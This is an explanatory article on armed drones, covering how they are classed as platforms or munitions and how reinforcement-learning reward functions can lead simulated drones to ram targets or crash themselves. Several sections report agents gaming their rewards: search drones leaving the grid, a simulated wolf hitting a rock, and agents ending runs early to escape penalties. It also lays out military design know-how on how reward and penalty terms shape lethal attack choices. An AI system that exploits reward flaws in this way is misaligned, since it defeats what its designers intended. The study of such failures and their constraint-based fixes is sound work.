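# Objective functions for military drones and the line between drone and missile

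## What makes an uncrewed aircraft a platform or a munition

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, flies without a pilot on board. Some armed drones release their weapons and fly home to collect more, and military writers call these platforms. Others have an explosive charge built into the airframe and blow up when they hit the target, so the aircraft itself is the munition. The difference affects what a drone costs and which treaties and export rules cover it. It also affects the software, because designers have to decide how much the aircraft's survival should count.

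The Turkish manufacturer Baykar builds a platform and a munition of nearly the same size. The figures below come from its product pages *Bayraktar TB2* and *The K2 Kamikaze Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*.

| | Bayraktar TB2 | K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 700 kg | 800 kg |
| Wingspan | 12 m | 10 m |
| Engine | 100 hp | 100 hp |
| Top speed | 110 knots | 110 knots |
| Endurance | 18+ hours | 13+ hours |
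| Payload | 150 kg | 200 kg |
| How it attacks | Releases guided munitions | Dives on the target |

Baykar's K2 can return and land if it does not attack. In March 2026, five of them took off from a test centre in north-western Turkey, flew in formation over the Gulf of Saros and, according to the news site DroneXL (2026), returned to the runway. Baykar's announcement, *K2 Kamikaze UAV Takes the Field* (2026), nevertheless puts the aircraft in the "expendable" category and describes a version that would drop its munitions and return to base as the next step in development.

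Outside sources disagree on what to call the K2. DroneXL calls it a loitering munition, while the defence publisher Janes classes it as a one-way attack drone. A loitering munition waits or searches over an area before it dives, whereas a one-way attack drone usually flies straight to a target chosen before launch.

### Objective functions, rewards and constraints

Baykar's TB2 attacks by releasing a weapon, and the only attack modes Baykar lists for the K2 are dives. Some other aircraft could either fire from a distance or fly into the target. If software selects between the two, which one it selects depends on its objective function, the quantity that designers build or train the system to maximize.

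In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, the objective function is the total reward. *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) describes the usual loop. The software, or "agent", starts in some state, such as a position, speed and fuel level. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training repeats this loop many times and adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action for each state, to increase the total reward it can expect. One run from start to finish is an episode.

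In *Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks* (2022), a simulated 5 kg drone flew inside a box 10 km wide and 3 km high. Leaving the box or spinning faster than 20 radians (about three turns) per second ended the run and incurred a 100-point penalty. Ending a run also cuts off all later rewards and penalties, so an agent that faces only further penalties can score better by ending the run early.

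*DSSE* (Castanares, de Abreu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which drones search a grid of sea for a shipwrecked person. Each drone can move in four directions or search the cell below it. In early experiments, a drone lost 1,000 points for leaving the grid, while one that stayed, searched and found nobody ended with about −2,000. The drones learned to leave at once. The training had worked correctly, since leaving gave the higher score, so the designers raised the penalty for leaving to 100,000 points.

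They applied the same reasoning to collisions. In the text, the penalty is 2,000 points for a crash and 1,000 for a failed search because, they explain, the drones would otherwise learn to crash to avoid the worse score. The paper's summary table gives different values, so the order of the penalties matters more than the exact numbers. The crash penalty was a precaution, whereas they had observed the drones leaving the grid.

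A large enough reward can outweigh even a penalty of 100,000 points, so the penalty does not prohibit the action. A constraint is a limit that the system must obey however much this lowers its score. In the search simulator, a constraint would remove the outward move from the list of actions whenever a drone reaches the edge. For an armed aircraft, it might be a minimum distance from the target that applies whatever the score. Designers often use penalties where they mean constraints, because a penalty is only one more term in a sum. The policy then keeps to the limit only while doing so gives a higher score.

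Most reward functions for aircraft have several such terms. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) adds up four: a reward for navigation, a penalty for coming under enemy radar, a penalty tied to the boundary and a penalty for terminal failure. The navigation term includes −λ(d<sub>t</sub> − d<sub>t−1</sub>), where d<sub>t</sub> is the distance to the target at step t and λ is a weight that the designer sets. This expression is positive when the aircraft has moved closer since the last step, so the aircraft receives a small reward for every metre gained and then a large bonus on arrival. Rewarding progress in this way is called reward shaping, and it helps because an agent that gets no feedback until the end of a long flight has very little to learn from. The relative size of the terms determines how much danger the aircraft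 will accept to reach its target.

### Reusable, attritable and expendable

Procurement officials also classify uncrewed aircraft by how much losing one matters. A reusable aircraft is meant to fly again, and an expendable one is meant for a single use. "Attritable" aircraft fall between the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the US Defense Department and the Air Force have applied the word to uncrewed aircraft that are "purpose-designed and routinely reusable" but cheap enough for a commander to tolerate putting them at risk. By this definition, an attritable aircraft normally returns from its missions.

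It is unclear how cheap a drone must be to count as attritable. In 2020 the Air Force suggested $2 million to $20 million per aircraft. The Army calls its Launched Effects drones "attritable or optionally recoverable", and its fiscal 2025 budget request works out to about $501,000 per system. The House of Representatives tried to set a legal cap of $10 million for attritable versions of the Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, with a cheaper "expendable" category and a more expensive "exquisite" one. The Air Force objected, and the final act left the provision out. A House committee later complained that the Pentagon's definition "remains ambiguous", which seems fair because the price of an attritable system can vary by a factor of forty.

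DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), a report from a Defense Department information centre, describes a spectrum with no sharp borders. At one end are expendable systems, "intended to be lost", and at the other are crewed aircraft, which the owner plans to get back.

The Congressional Research Service found no public Pentagon definition of a one-way attack drone. It reports that in practice the department uses the term for a single-use aircraft with an integrated warhead, though operators can recover and reuse some of them in certain circumstances. Terms such as "expendable" and "one-way" describe what the owner intends and can afford, not what the machine can physically do.

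### Why size does not settle it

Armed forces also sort drones by size. The Pentagon has five groups, based on maximum take-off weight, normal operating altitude and speed. Group 1 goes up to 20 pounds, Group 2 to 55 and Group 3 to 1,320, with normal ceilings of 1,200, 3,500 and 18,000 feet, according to the counter-drone site CUAS Hub. Groups 4 and 5 both weigh more than that but differ in altitude. Group 4 usually flies below 18,000 feet and Group 5 well above, according to *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

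NATO sorts uncrewed aircraft into three classes by weight, divided at 150 kg and 600 kg. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Strategic Concept of Employment for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in NATO* (2010) traces the first line to NATO's certification standards, which do not apply below 150 kg, and the second to the maximum weight of a civilian light sport aircraft. The American boundaries have a similar origin. For instance, the 55-pound line matches the one civil regulators use for small drones.

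The US military's groups and NATO's classes for drones are meant for people who certify aircraft, train crews and keep drones away from airliners. For those purposes, it hardly matters whether an aircraft carries its explosive under the wing or inside the fuselage. The TB2 weighs about 1,540 pounds and normally operates at 16,000 feet, while the K2 weighs about 1,760 pounds and operates at 8,000 feet, so both belong in Group 4 and in NATO's Class III.

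### Definitions and tests

NATO's definition of a missile, which dates from 2009, also does not depend on whether the weapon returns. It covers any self-propelled munition whose path is controlled during flight (NATO, 2019). Whether a drone is a missile therefore depends on whether it counts as a munition. A K2 on its attack run seems to qualify, since it propels and steers itself and delivers a warhead.

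It also seems to qualify as an unmanned aircraft. *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles* (Schmidt and Haider, 2021) reports that NATO's definition of that term covers expendable or recoverable aircraft with lethal or non-lethal payloads, but excludes cruise missiles. The exclusion helps little without a way to tell a cruise missile from an expendable aircraft with a lethal payload. Schmidt and Haider, two officers writing for the same air-power centre, conclude that a line between ordnance and unmanned aircraft is no longer useful, because an unmanned aircraft can serve as ordnance.

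Treaty negotiators and export officials have to draw a line between drones and missiles. They and the analysts who follow their work have used six tests, several of which appear in *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), from the German arms-control review CNTR Monitor.

- Return: did the designers mean the aircraft to come back? The United States used this test when it defended its armed drones as "two-way, reusable systems" in a treaty dispute with Russia, and the German government uses it to set loitering munitions apart from drones.
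- Built-in warhead: is the explosive part of the aircraft, or a separate weapon that the aircraft releases?
- Ability to wait or abort: once in the air, can it circle, choose among targets or break off?
- Speed: does it fly at the pace of a propeller aircraft or of a jet? In 2020 Washington moved to exempt drones slower than 800 km/h from its strictest export rule.
- Range and payload: can it carry 500 kg over 300 km? That is the threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among exporting states that dates from 1987.
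- Human control: does a person steer it or approve the strike, or does it complete the attack alone?

Whether the K2 counts as a drone or a munition depends on the test. Its warhead makes it a munition. Its speed of about 200 km/h and its 200 kg payload make it a drone, although its range of over 2,000 km far exceeds the MTCR figure. It can land if it has not carried out an attack.

Speed, range and payload are weaker tests than some others because they describe differences of degree. Export officials still have reason to care about them, since they measure how dangerous a weapon is and how hard it is to stop. *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*, a primer on classification from the newsletter Missile Matters, treats the differences between cruise missiles and long-range attack drones as ones of degree and counts both as missiles.

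Human control does little to distinguish a platform from a munition. Soldiers in Ukraine steer small racing drones into tanks by watching a video feed from the nose, so a drone can be under close human control and still be destroyed in its own attack. The best tests are whether the aircraft is designed to return and whether its warhead is built in. Even these can fail with small drones because, as CNTR Monitor notes, the same model can scout in one role and destroy itself in another. It adds that governments rarely choose technical definitions without a political motive. The treaty dispute is an example, since each side favoured the test that suited its own case.

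### Three causes of self-destruction

A drone may destroy itself in an attack because of its hardware, an order or its software. These cases look the same from the ground but need very different remedies.

When the warhead is part of the fuselage and the aircraft can attack only by diving into its target, the hardware ensures that a successful attack destroys the aircraft, whatever its software computes. Baykar's K2 fits this description once its attack begins. Baykar would have to change the aircraft itself to avoid the loss, as it would with the planned version that releases munitions.

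In other cases a person decides, as when a pilot steers a racing drone into a tank. Commanders also accept losses without ordering them. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre described how commanders sent uncrewed aircraft on high-priority missions in bad weather, with maintenance problems or low on fuel, when they would not normally have let a crewed aircraft fly. Objections to losses of this kind are best directed at the orders and the rules behind them.

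In the remaining case, the aircraft could have attacked and survived, and nobody ordered it to destroy itself. It does so because its policy gives that action the highest expected score. If the designers meant the aircraft to return, this is kamikaze behaviour in the sense that matters for software design, and it is the only one of these cases that is an objective-function problem. The search drones that fled their grid are a similar but harmless case. They could have stayed, as their designers wanted, but left because of a value in the reward function.

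A person is to blame whether an order or a reward sends a drone into its target, because people write both. But a commander who orders a drone into a target knows what will happen to it, while Castanares and colleagues learned what their reward favoured only by running the experiment. An experimenter can test which was the cause by changing only the reward and keeping the aircraft and orders the same. If the aircraft then starts coming home, the objective function was the reason it had not been returning.

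## When destroying itself is a drone's best move

Suppose an armed drone has found a target and can either fly into the target or release a weapon from a distance. The model below calculates which choice scores higher. It uses invented numbers and does not describe any real aircraft.

Destroying the target is worth V points. A released weapon destroys it with probability p, and ramming destroys it with probability q. An aircraft that releases its weapon survives the fight with probability s, while one that rams never survives, even if the target does. A surviving aircraft can go on to do other useful things, and the score it can expect from them is its continuation value, C. The expected scores are:

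- Releasing: pV + sC
- Ramming: qV

Ramming scores higher when (q − p)V is greater than sC. The left side is the gain from a more reliable attack, and the right side is the value of the aircraft's future use, which is lost by ramming.

Let V = 100, p = 0.6, q = 0.9 and s = 0.8. If training stops after a single fight, C is zero, because nothing the aircraft does afterwards can earn points. Ramming then earns an expected 90 points, and releasing earns 60. An agent that learns to ram has learned its task correctly, and further training will only make it ram more consistently. Releasing becomes the better choice once a surviving aircraft's value, C, exceeds 37.5 (30 divided by 0.8), a little over a third of the target's value.

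### Longer training runs

If every surviving aircraft meets another target just like the last one and always releases, then C = pV + sC, so C = pV/(1 − s) = 300. Releasing is better here because such an aircraft destroys three targets on average over five fights, whereas one that rams in its first fight destroys 0.9, worth only 90.

Even in this repeated case, ramming is the better choice if the fights are dangerous enough, because it sacrifices little when the aircraft would probably not survive anyway. With the same p and q, this is true when s is below 1/3.

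But training runs end, and C is zero in the last fight. In a run of two fights, the agent should therefore ram in the second and collect 90 points. In the first, releasing earns 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 132, which beats ramming. An agent that can tell which fight is the last will release in the first and ram in the second. In a run of ten fights, it will release up to nine times and then ram if it reaches the tenth. Longer runs make ramming rarer but don't eliminate it.

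A better remedy is to change how the software treats the end of the run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where a time limit cuts it short. Future value is zero after a termination but not after a truncation, and learning goes wrong if the software confuses them. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested the correction in a small grid with two goals. Once the software counted the value beyond the time limit, the agent learned to head for the more rewarding goal every time, which is the best choice when time is unlimited.

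For the drone, the correction means adding an estimate of C when the simulation reaches its time limit, while still treating a crash as a true ending. Estimating C requires the simulation to include what the drone could do after that limit. If an aircraft cannot fly home and rearm in the simulator, it is worth almost nothing once it has used up its weapons.

Discounting can also make ramming the best move again. Most training multiplies each reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, call 0.99 a standard value. With that factor, a reward 88 steps away, or 8.8 seconds at ten decisions per second, counts for only 41% of its full value. If the drone's targets are that far apart, ramming is the better choice even though the series of targets never ends.

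### Crashing to stop the penalties

The search drones that fled their grid ended their runs to avoid a worse score, and an aircraft can do the same by crashing, even without a target to ram. Designers often subtract a point per step to encourage speed. With 500 steps left, an agent that flies on until the end will lose 500 points. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points, crashing scores higher unless the agent expects to earn more than 400 points in that time.

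Kostrikov and colleagues found this early-termination bias in imitation learning, where software infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Common algorithms implicitly gave zero reward to everything after an episode ended, so agents gained by finishing early when the inferred rewards were negative. Rewards that were always positive acted as a survival bonus, and agents could collect them by looping near the expert's path without finishing the task. The researchers solved this by learning a reward for the end state as well.

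*DERAIL* (2020) includes a diagnostic test for this problem. An agent can move back and forth between two states or go to a third, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a bias towards ending early will do well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, so a developer who runs both can tell the bias from real skill.

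*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works will take an action that leads to certain immediate death if all rewards are negative, and will avoid it if rewards are never negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, because the value of being dead stays at zero. Anyone adjusting a reward function this way can't assume that only the differences between rewards matter.

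Trained agents can behave this way too. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a simulated wolf that earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for hitting a rock and 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was running into the rock, which lost it no more points than ten seconds of failed pursuit. One of the game's designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. Hunting had always been the wolf's best strategy, but it was still too poor a hunter to score better that way than by hitting the rock. For the drone that fights only once, ramming is the best strategy, so more training would not stop it from ramming.

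The opposite bias can also occur. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could press an emergency stop, which ended the episode. Early termination by itself taught the policy to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. As before, the remedy was to treat the stop as a truncation. Designers who want a drone to come home can therefore also ruin the mission by making the drone lose too much reward when a run ends.

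### Penalties for losing the aircraft

The most obvious remedy for ramming is to subtract L points whenever the aircraft does not survive. With C at zero, releasing earns 60 − 0.2L and ramming earns 90 − L, so releasing wins once L exceeds 37.5. This is the same break-even as before, because releasing saves the aircraft with probability s in both cases, and earning 37.5 points later affects the comparison as much as avoiding a loss of 37.5 points now. L can therefore stand in for future points that the training leaves out. Designers who use both C and L have to compare (q − p)V with s(C + L), or they may count the aircraft's value twice.

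If the target is worth $10 million, ramming is worthwhile only when L, the penalty for losing the drone, is below $3.75 million. On price alone, a $501,000 drone like the Army's Launched Effects systems should ram, and a $20 million aircraft should not. Self-destruction is a design fault only if L is lower than the owner's real loss.

An agent that can also turn away from the fight, at no risk and for no points, may respond to a large penalty by not fighting at all:

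| Loss penalty L | Ramming | Releasing | Turning away | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 0 | Ram |
| 37.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0 | Ram or release |
| 100 | −10 | 40 | 0 | Release |
| 300 | −210 | 0 | 0 | Release or turn away |
| 400 | −310 | −20 | 0 | Turn away |

Any L between 37.5 and 300 gives the intended behaviour, but this range shrinks as fights get more dangerous. At s = 0.5 it runs from 60 to 120, and at s = 1/3 it disappears. When s is lower still, no value of L makes the agent release its weapon, and as L rises the agent switches directly from ramming to turning away.

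The right penalty also depends on the target. If the target is worth 200 points, ramming gains 60 points over releasing, and L has to exceed 75 to prevent it. A penalty of 50 therefore stops the aircraft from ramming an ordinary target but not a valuable one. *CSPO* (2026) raises the similar objection that penalty methods in general often need large coefficients, which vary from problem to problem and can make the agent overly conservative.

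A larger penalty may not change what the agent learns. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal without hitting two pillars. When only touching a pillar was penalized, the arm's hand passed within 9.6 mm of it, since near misses carried no penalty. The arm had no information about the pillars' size, so it began to hit them when Hao made them thicker. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. A penalty that began 80 mm from the pillar and grew as the hand came closer widened the gap to 47.9 mm, but made the path about 19% longer. A drone's designers could likewise penalize closeness to the target, so that the agent starts losing reward before it crashes.

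Designers can also withhold the reward for ramming. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives a success reward when a missile downs the opponent but none when ramming does. In the model, ramming would then earn zero.

### Caps on average losses

Constrained reinforcement learning limits drone losses instead of counting them in the score. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Altman (1999) with the formal framework and Achiam and colleagues (2017) with extending it to deep learning. The limit usually applies to average losses, so a drone can still ram some targets as long as the average stays within the limit.

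Suppose the force may lose aircraft in at most 50% of fights. Releasing loses 20% of aircraft and ramming loses all of them. If x is the share of fights in which the agent rams, the loss rate is 0.2 + 0.8x, which reaches 50% at x = 0.375. So the agent can ram in 37.5% of fights and obey the cap. It will use the whole allowance, because each ramming adds 30 points, and its average score rises from 60 to 71.25. (That 37.5 was also the break-even value of C is a coincidence.)

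A 20% cap on losses would stop the ramming, but only if s is 0.8. If enemy fire is heavier and s is 0.7, releasing loses 30% of aircraft even if none ram, and an agent under the cap has to avoid a third of its fights. The cap counts losses of every kind, so it restricts an aircraft under heavy fire as much as one that rams.

No fixed penalty would produce this mixture of ramming and releasing. Below L = 37.5 the best policy always rams, above it the best policy always releases, and at exactly 37.5 any mixture scores the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove the general point with a patrol problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. It can do this by tossing a coin at every move, but no fixed weighting of the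 rewards ensures that it learns to do so.

Many algorithms enforce a cap by raising the penalty while losses are too high and lowering it when they are not. In the drone example, the penalty would hover around 37.5, and the agent would alternate between periods of ramming and periods of releasing. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this meets the cap in the long run if the adjustment continues while the agent operates, but they give no such guarantee for a policy frozen partway. In principle, a manufacturer could stop training at the wrong moment and ship a drone that rams in every fight, even though the average over training met the cap.

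An average can also hide violations that are concentrated in one scenario. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained software to plan strikes by crewed aircraft in the wargame *Command: Modern Operations*. A mission broke the rules if a crewed aircraft was lost, returned with less than 15% of its fuel, or entered closed airspace. At most 5% of missions were allowed to break the rules. Two policies trained under an average cap met that limit overall, with violations in 3.4% and 3.9% of test missions, but all their violations occurred in one of the five scenarios, where the rates were 17% and 19.5%.

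### Banning the act

A ban on ramming does not depend on averages. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of heating control, calls this kind of limit a hard constraint and a weighted penalty a soft one. Under a hard constraint against ramming, the drone can either release for 60 points or turn away for none, so it releases, however valuable the target and however low its own chance of survival. The ban lowers the drone's score by 30 points per fight in the single-fight case, but it prevents ramming even in the dangerous fights where no penalty does.

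When ramming is a separate command, the software can remove it from the list of options, a technique called masking. Bagci and colleagues masked routes through closed airspace, which a planner can check on a map before take-off. Their unconstrained agent broke the rules in 44% of test missions, and 1,000 of its 1,325 violations were entries into closed airspace. The reward did not account for closed airspace, and routes through it scored slightly better. An agent with the mask entered it in none of 6,000 test missions. That agent still lost crewed aircraft, because a planner cannot tell from a map beforehand which missions will end in such a loss.

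A drone that controls its own flight may have no ramming command to delete. Its software sets the direction and throttle many times a second, and ramming is just flying a course that ends at the target. A ban on ramming therefore has to set a minimum distance from the target, and the software has to predict which movements would break it. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) describes such a method, called projection, for heating and ventilation. If a model predicts that the policy's chosen action would be unacceptable, projection changes it to an acceptable one before the system acts. Projection will probably work less well against an enemy vehicle than in a building, because the vehicle may swerve in a way the model did not predict.

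Other methods put the ban into the reward. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier approach by Sootla and colleagues that gives the agent a reward of minus infinity once it has broken its limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a milder version for a simulated robot with legs and an arm. A violation reduces the reward for that step and all later ones by a share that grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum the designer sets.

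In the single fight, a 25% cut would leave ramming with 67.5 points, still more than releasing would earn. The cut has to exceed one third to change the decision. The lunar paper accordingly describes its soft constraints as strong preferences, not guarantees. Only a cut of 100% removes the trade-off. The method also assumes that the agent has positive rewards to lose. If it can expect only penalties, cutting them off improves its total.

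Strict limits make learning harder as well. Bagci and colleagues built a learner that could choose only plans its own risk model rated safe enough. When it used its preferred plans, it broke the rules in 16 of 3,000 test missions. Where it attacked effectively, it scored 0.690, compared with 0.692 for the unconstrained agent. But in two of the five scenarios it mostly kept the aircraft at home, although a safe and effective plan existed in both.

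The learner had too little evidence that its plans would follow the rules. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the rules at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation. Each violation in training barred the learner from trying uncertain plans in that scenario for about 20 missions, so it often didn't gather enough trials. It stayed at home because it had not found a better move, whereas an agent with an excessive loss penalty turns away because that is its best move. Both safety records would look perfect, so Bagci and colleagues want developers to report how often a system declines to attack as well as how often it breaks the rules.

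### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the designer knows all the numbers. If s turns out to be 0.5 instead of 0.8, the break-even penalty rises from 37.5 to 60, and a drone with a penalty of 50 will start ramming again. V is probably harder to estimate than s. The software may have mistaken a tractor for a tank, in which case destroying it has negative value.

The model does not include bystanders. It is unclear whether crashing the drone or using its weapon would endanger them more, since the drone may hit more precisely but also brings its fuel and any remaining munitions. A designer could subtract points for expected harm to civilians, but a valuable enough target would outweigh that penalty, just as it outweighs a penalty for losing the drone. That is a reason to use a hard limit instead, even though the software can only estimate who is nearby.

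The model also assumes that the enemy never adapts. Real opponents who see drones ramming will put up nets and decoys or open fire earlier, and q will fall. Once q drops to 0.6, ramming has no advantage even for a drone with no future missions. But the enemy can also exploit a ban on ramming. A crew that knows a drone must stay 200 metres away can let it approach without fearing a collision, and may park where the drone's released weapons cannot reach.

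## How published air-combat simulations reward survival and ramming

Researchers who train software for simulated air combat usually publish the full reward function, which shows what an agent gains by destroying its opponent, what it loses when its own aircraft goes down and how a collision affects its score. These values differ widely across five studies from 2023 to 2026, partly because the agents have different jobs. One hunts with a missile, two dogfight, one scouts and one only has to catch another drone.

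### Withholding the reward for ramming

*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) is another version of the pursuit-lock-launch paper. Its simulated drone carried one missile. To win, the drone had to chase another aircraft, keep it within 15 degrees of the drone's own course and 100 to 3,000 metres away for five seconds, and then fire. The opponent flew straight, weaved or circled, but never fired back.

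The reward for success is 800 points, and ramming does not earn it. At every step the drone loses points in proportion to its distance from the opponent and to the angle between its course and the opponent's position. It also loses 6 points for firing and 4 points for each step it flies too high or too low. There is no penalty for losing the drone itself. The trained agent learned to attack both by ramming and by missile. Missile attacks scored higher, and the best version of the agent hit with missiles in 96.5% to 100% of test runs, depending on how the opponent flew.

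Withholding the 800 points makes ramming score lower than a missile hit, but not lower than every alternative. The distance and angle penalties both fall to zero when the drone points straight at its opponent at zero distance, which is a collision. These penalties also add up quickly. Against an opponent flying straight, the best agent averaged 72 points, so penalties must have cancelled more than 700 of the 800 points it earned for the hit. A run ends when the opponent goes down, so a drone that has wasted its missile can apparently stop the penalties by ramming.

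Two standard algorithms that Li and colleagues tested for comparison, TD3 and DSAC-v2, tended to fire too early and miss, but sometimes brought the opponent down by colliding with it. Li and colleagues interpret these collisions as a sign that the agents had learned to pursue well. Ramming may also have been the best move the agents had left, and the published results don't show which explanation is right. If ramming was their best move, only a large collision penalty would have deterred them, because they averaged between −791 and −2,233 points a run.

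Withholding a reward also gives the drone no incentive to survive. It removes the gain from one kind of attack, but a drone that flies into the ground or enemy fire receives no extra penalty. A penalty for losing the aircraft applies in all these cases.

### Penalties for losing the aircraft

*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (Tasbas, Sahin and Ure, 2023) describes an agent trained by fighting a copy of itself. At each step the agent earns up to 1 point for being behind its opponent, within 100 metres and pointing at it. It loses up to 1 point when the positions are reversed. If the two aircraft come within 10 metres of each other, that counts as a crash and scores −1.

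The −1 penalty for a crash is therefore no larger than the penalty for a single step with an opponent directly behind. It is also small next to the roughly 100 points that the best agents scored in a run of 200 steps. Tasbas and colleagues do not specify whether a crash ends the run, which matters much more than the size of the penalty. If it does, an agent in a good position would lose dozens of future points by crashing, but one with an enemy on its tail would avoid dozens of future penalties and so have an incentive to crash.

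In 1,000 test fights against an agent trained without self-play, the self-play agent won 726, lost 99 and tied the rest. Tasbas and colleagues did not report the number of crashes, so it is unclear whether the penalty worked. The agents also saw their opponent's position with random errors of several metres, so even an agent that had learned to keep to the 10-metre limit would have found it hard to do so.

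Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, penalized losses more heavily. Their aircraft fight two against two with cannon and rockets, in a flat simulation based on the Rafale fighter. An aircraft earns between 1 and 2 points for a kill. It loses 2 points if an opponent shoots it down, 2 if it shoots down a teammate and 5 if it leaves the area. The researchers wanted failure to outweigh success, so an aircraft that shoots down two opponents and then leaves the area scores at most 4 − 5 = −1.

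With these values, if nothing else affects the score, fighting is worthwhile only when the agent expects at least one to two kills for each time it goes down, depending on how many points a kill brings. The researchers also trained a commander, a second policy that tells each aircraft whether to fight or escape, and its rewards weigh a lost aircraft differently. The commander gains 1 point for a kill and loses 1 for a lost aircraft, so it should accept losing one aircraft per kill.

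Discounting weakens the penalty. With the factor of 0.95 per step that Selmonaj and colleagues use, a kill worth 1.5 points now outweighs a loss six steps later, because the 2-point penalty then counts for only 1.47. An agent could therefore learn to accept a trade that the researchers meant to rule out. Most of the defeats that remained after training came from head-on encounters in which both aircraft fired at once. This style of attack is also associated with Heron Systems' agent, which won a Pentagon dogfighting contest in 2020.

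The 2-point penalty, however, is not evidence about ramming. In this simulation, an aircraft goes down if a cannon or rocket hits it or if it reaches the edge of the map. Collisions between aircraft are not listed as a cause, so the agents probably had no way to ram.

*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes an unarmed scout drone that has to reach a target area past five slower enemy drones. The scout receives a penalty for terminal failure once it has spent too long under attack. The paper does not give the size of the penalty or the time limit, so readers cannot work out how much danger the scout should accept to reach its target.

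The scout switches between three specialist policies, following the one whose top-rated move is furthest above that policy's average rating. One specialist ignores threats, and another, the evasion specialist, trains with a heavy penalty for staying exposed. Because the ratings are in points, raising the exposure penalty may also make the scout follow the evasion specialist more often. The scout reached its target in 88% of 50 test runs.

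### Paying the drone to make contact

Giral, Gomez and Le Clainche (2024), in *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to catch intruders near airports. The drone earns 2,000 points for coming within a set distance of the intruder, which ends the run. Until then, it loses up to 1 point per step, and less when it is close. There is no penalty for a collision.

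This is a missile's objective, because all the reward comes from closing the distance and nothing that happens to the pursuer afterwards can change its score. In the release-or-ram model, the pursuer's continuation value is zero. The purpose is civilian, and a drone that fires a net could use the same policy. But a drone carrying an explosive would fly much the same course under that policy, and only the hardware would determine whether the pursuer survives the catch.

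The drone does lose 2,000 points if it drops below 2,000 feet, but Giral and colleagues added this penalty because their flight simulator produces errors near the ground, not to discourage crashing. Similarly, the Swiss dogfights deduct 5 points for leaving the area, more than for being shot down. Any air force would rather have an aircraft cross a boundary than lose it. In both studies, the largest penalty keeps the aircraft inside the simulation, and a developer who reused the reward function for a real drone would need to choose a new value for that penalty.

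The best pursuer averaged between 1,849 and 1,909 points across four kinds of evasion, including one in which a person steered the intruder. In one test it caught the intruder in 172 steps, or about 14 seconds, while another algorithm took 328 steps. A third algorithm averaged only 27 points against one kind of evasion, with a standard deviation of 1,987. A roughly even split between catches and altitude violations would produce such a result.

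| Study | What earns points | What losing the aircraft costs | What a collision earns | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 800 for a missile hit | Nothing | No success reward | Learned both ramming and missile attacks |
| Tasbas and colleagues | Up to 1 per step behind the opponent | 1 for a crash | −1 | Won 726 of 1,000 fights; no crash count |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | 1 to 2 per kill | 2 if shot down, 5 for leaving the area | No term | Most remaining defeats came head-on |
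| *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning* | Progress towards the target and arrival | A penalty of unstated size after too long under attack | No term | Reached the target in 88% of runs |
| Giral and colleagues | 2,000 for closing within a set distance | 2,000 for dropping below 2,000 feet | 2,000, as a catch | Best agent averaged over 1,800 |

### Whether the terms caused the behaviour

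None of the five studies reports retraining its agent without the collision or loss term, so the effect of these terms can only be inferred from the arithmetic. In the missile study, for example, the agent also imitated 20 successful runs by a rule-based pilot that fired whenever it had a lock. That alone might explain why it came to prefer missiles. A direct test would give 800 points for ramming too, leave everything else unchanged and count the collisions.

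The scouting paper does report a test with a component removed, but that component was the module that predicts enemy movements. Without it, success fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of four runs out of 50.

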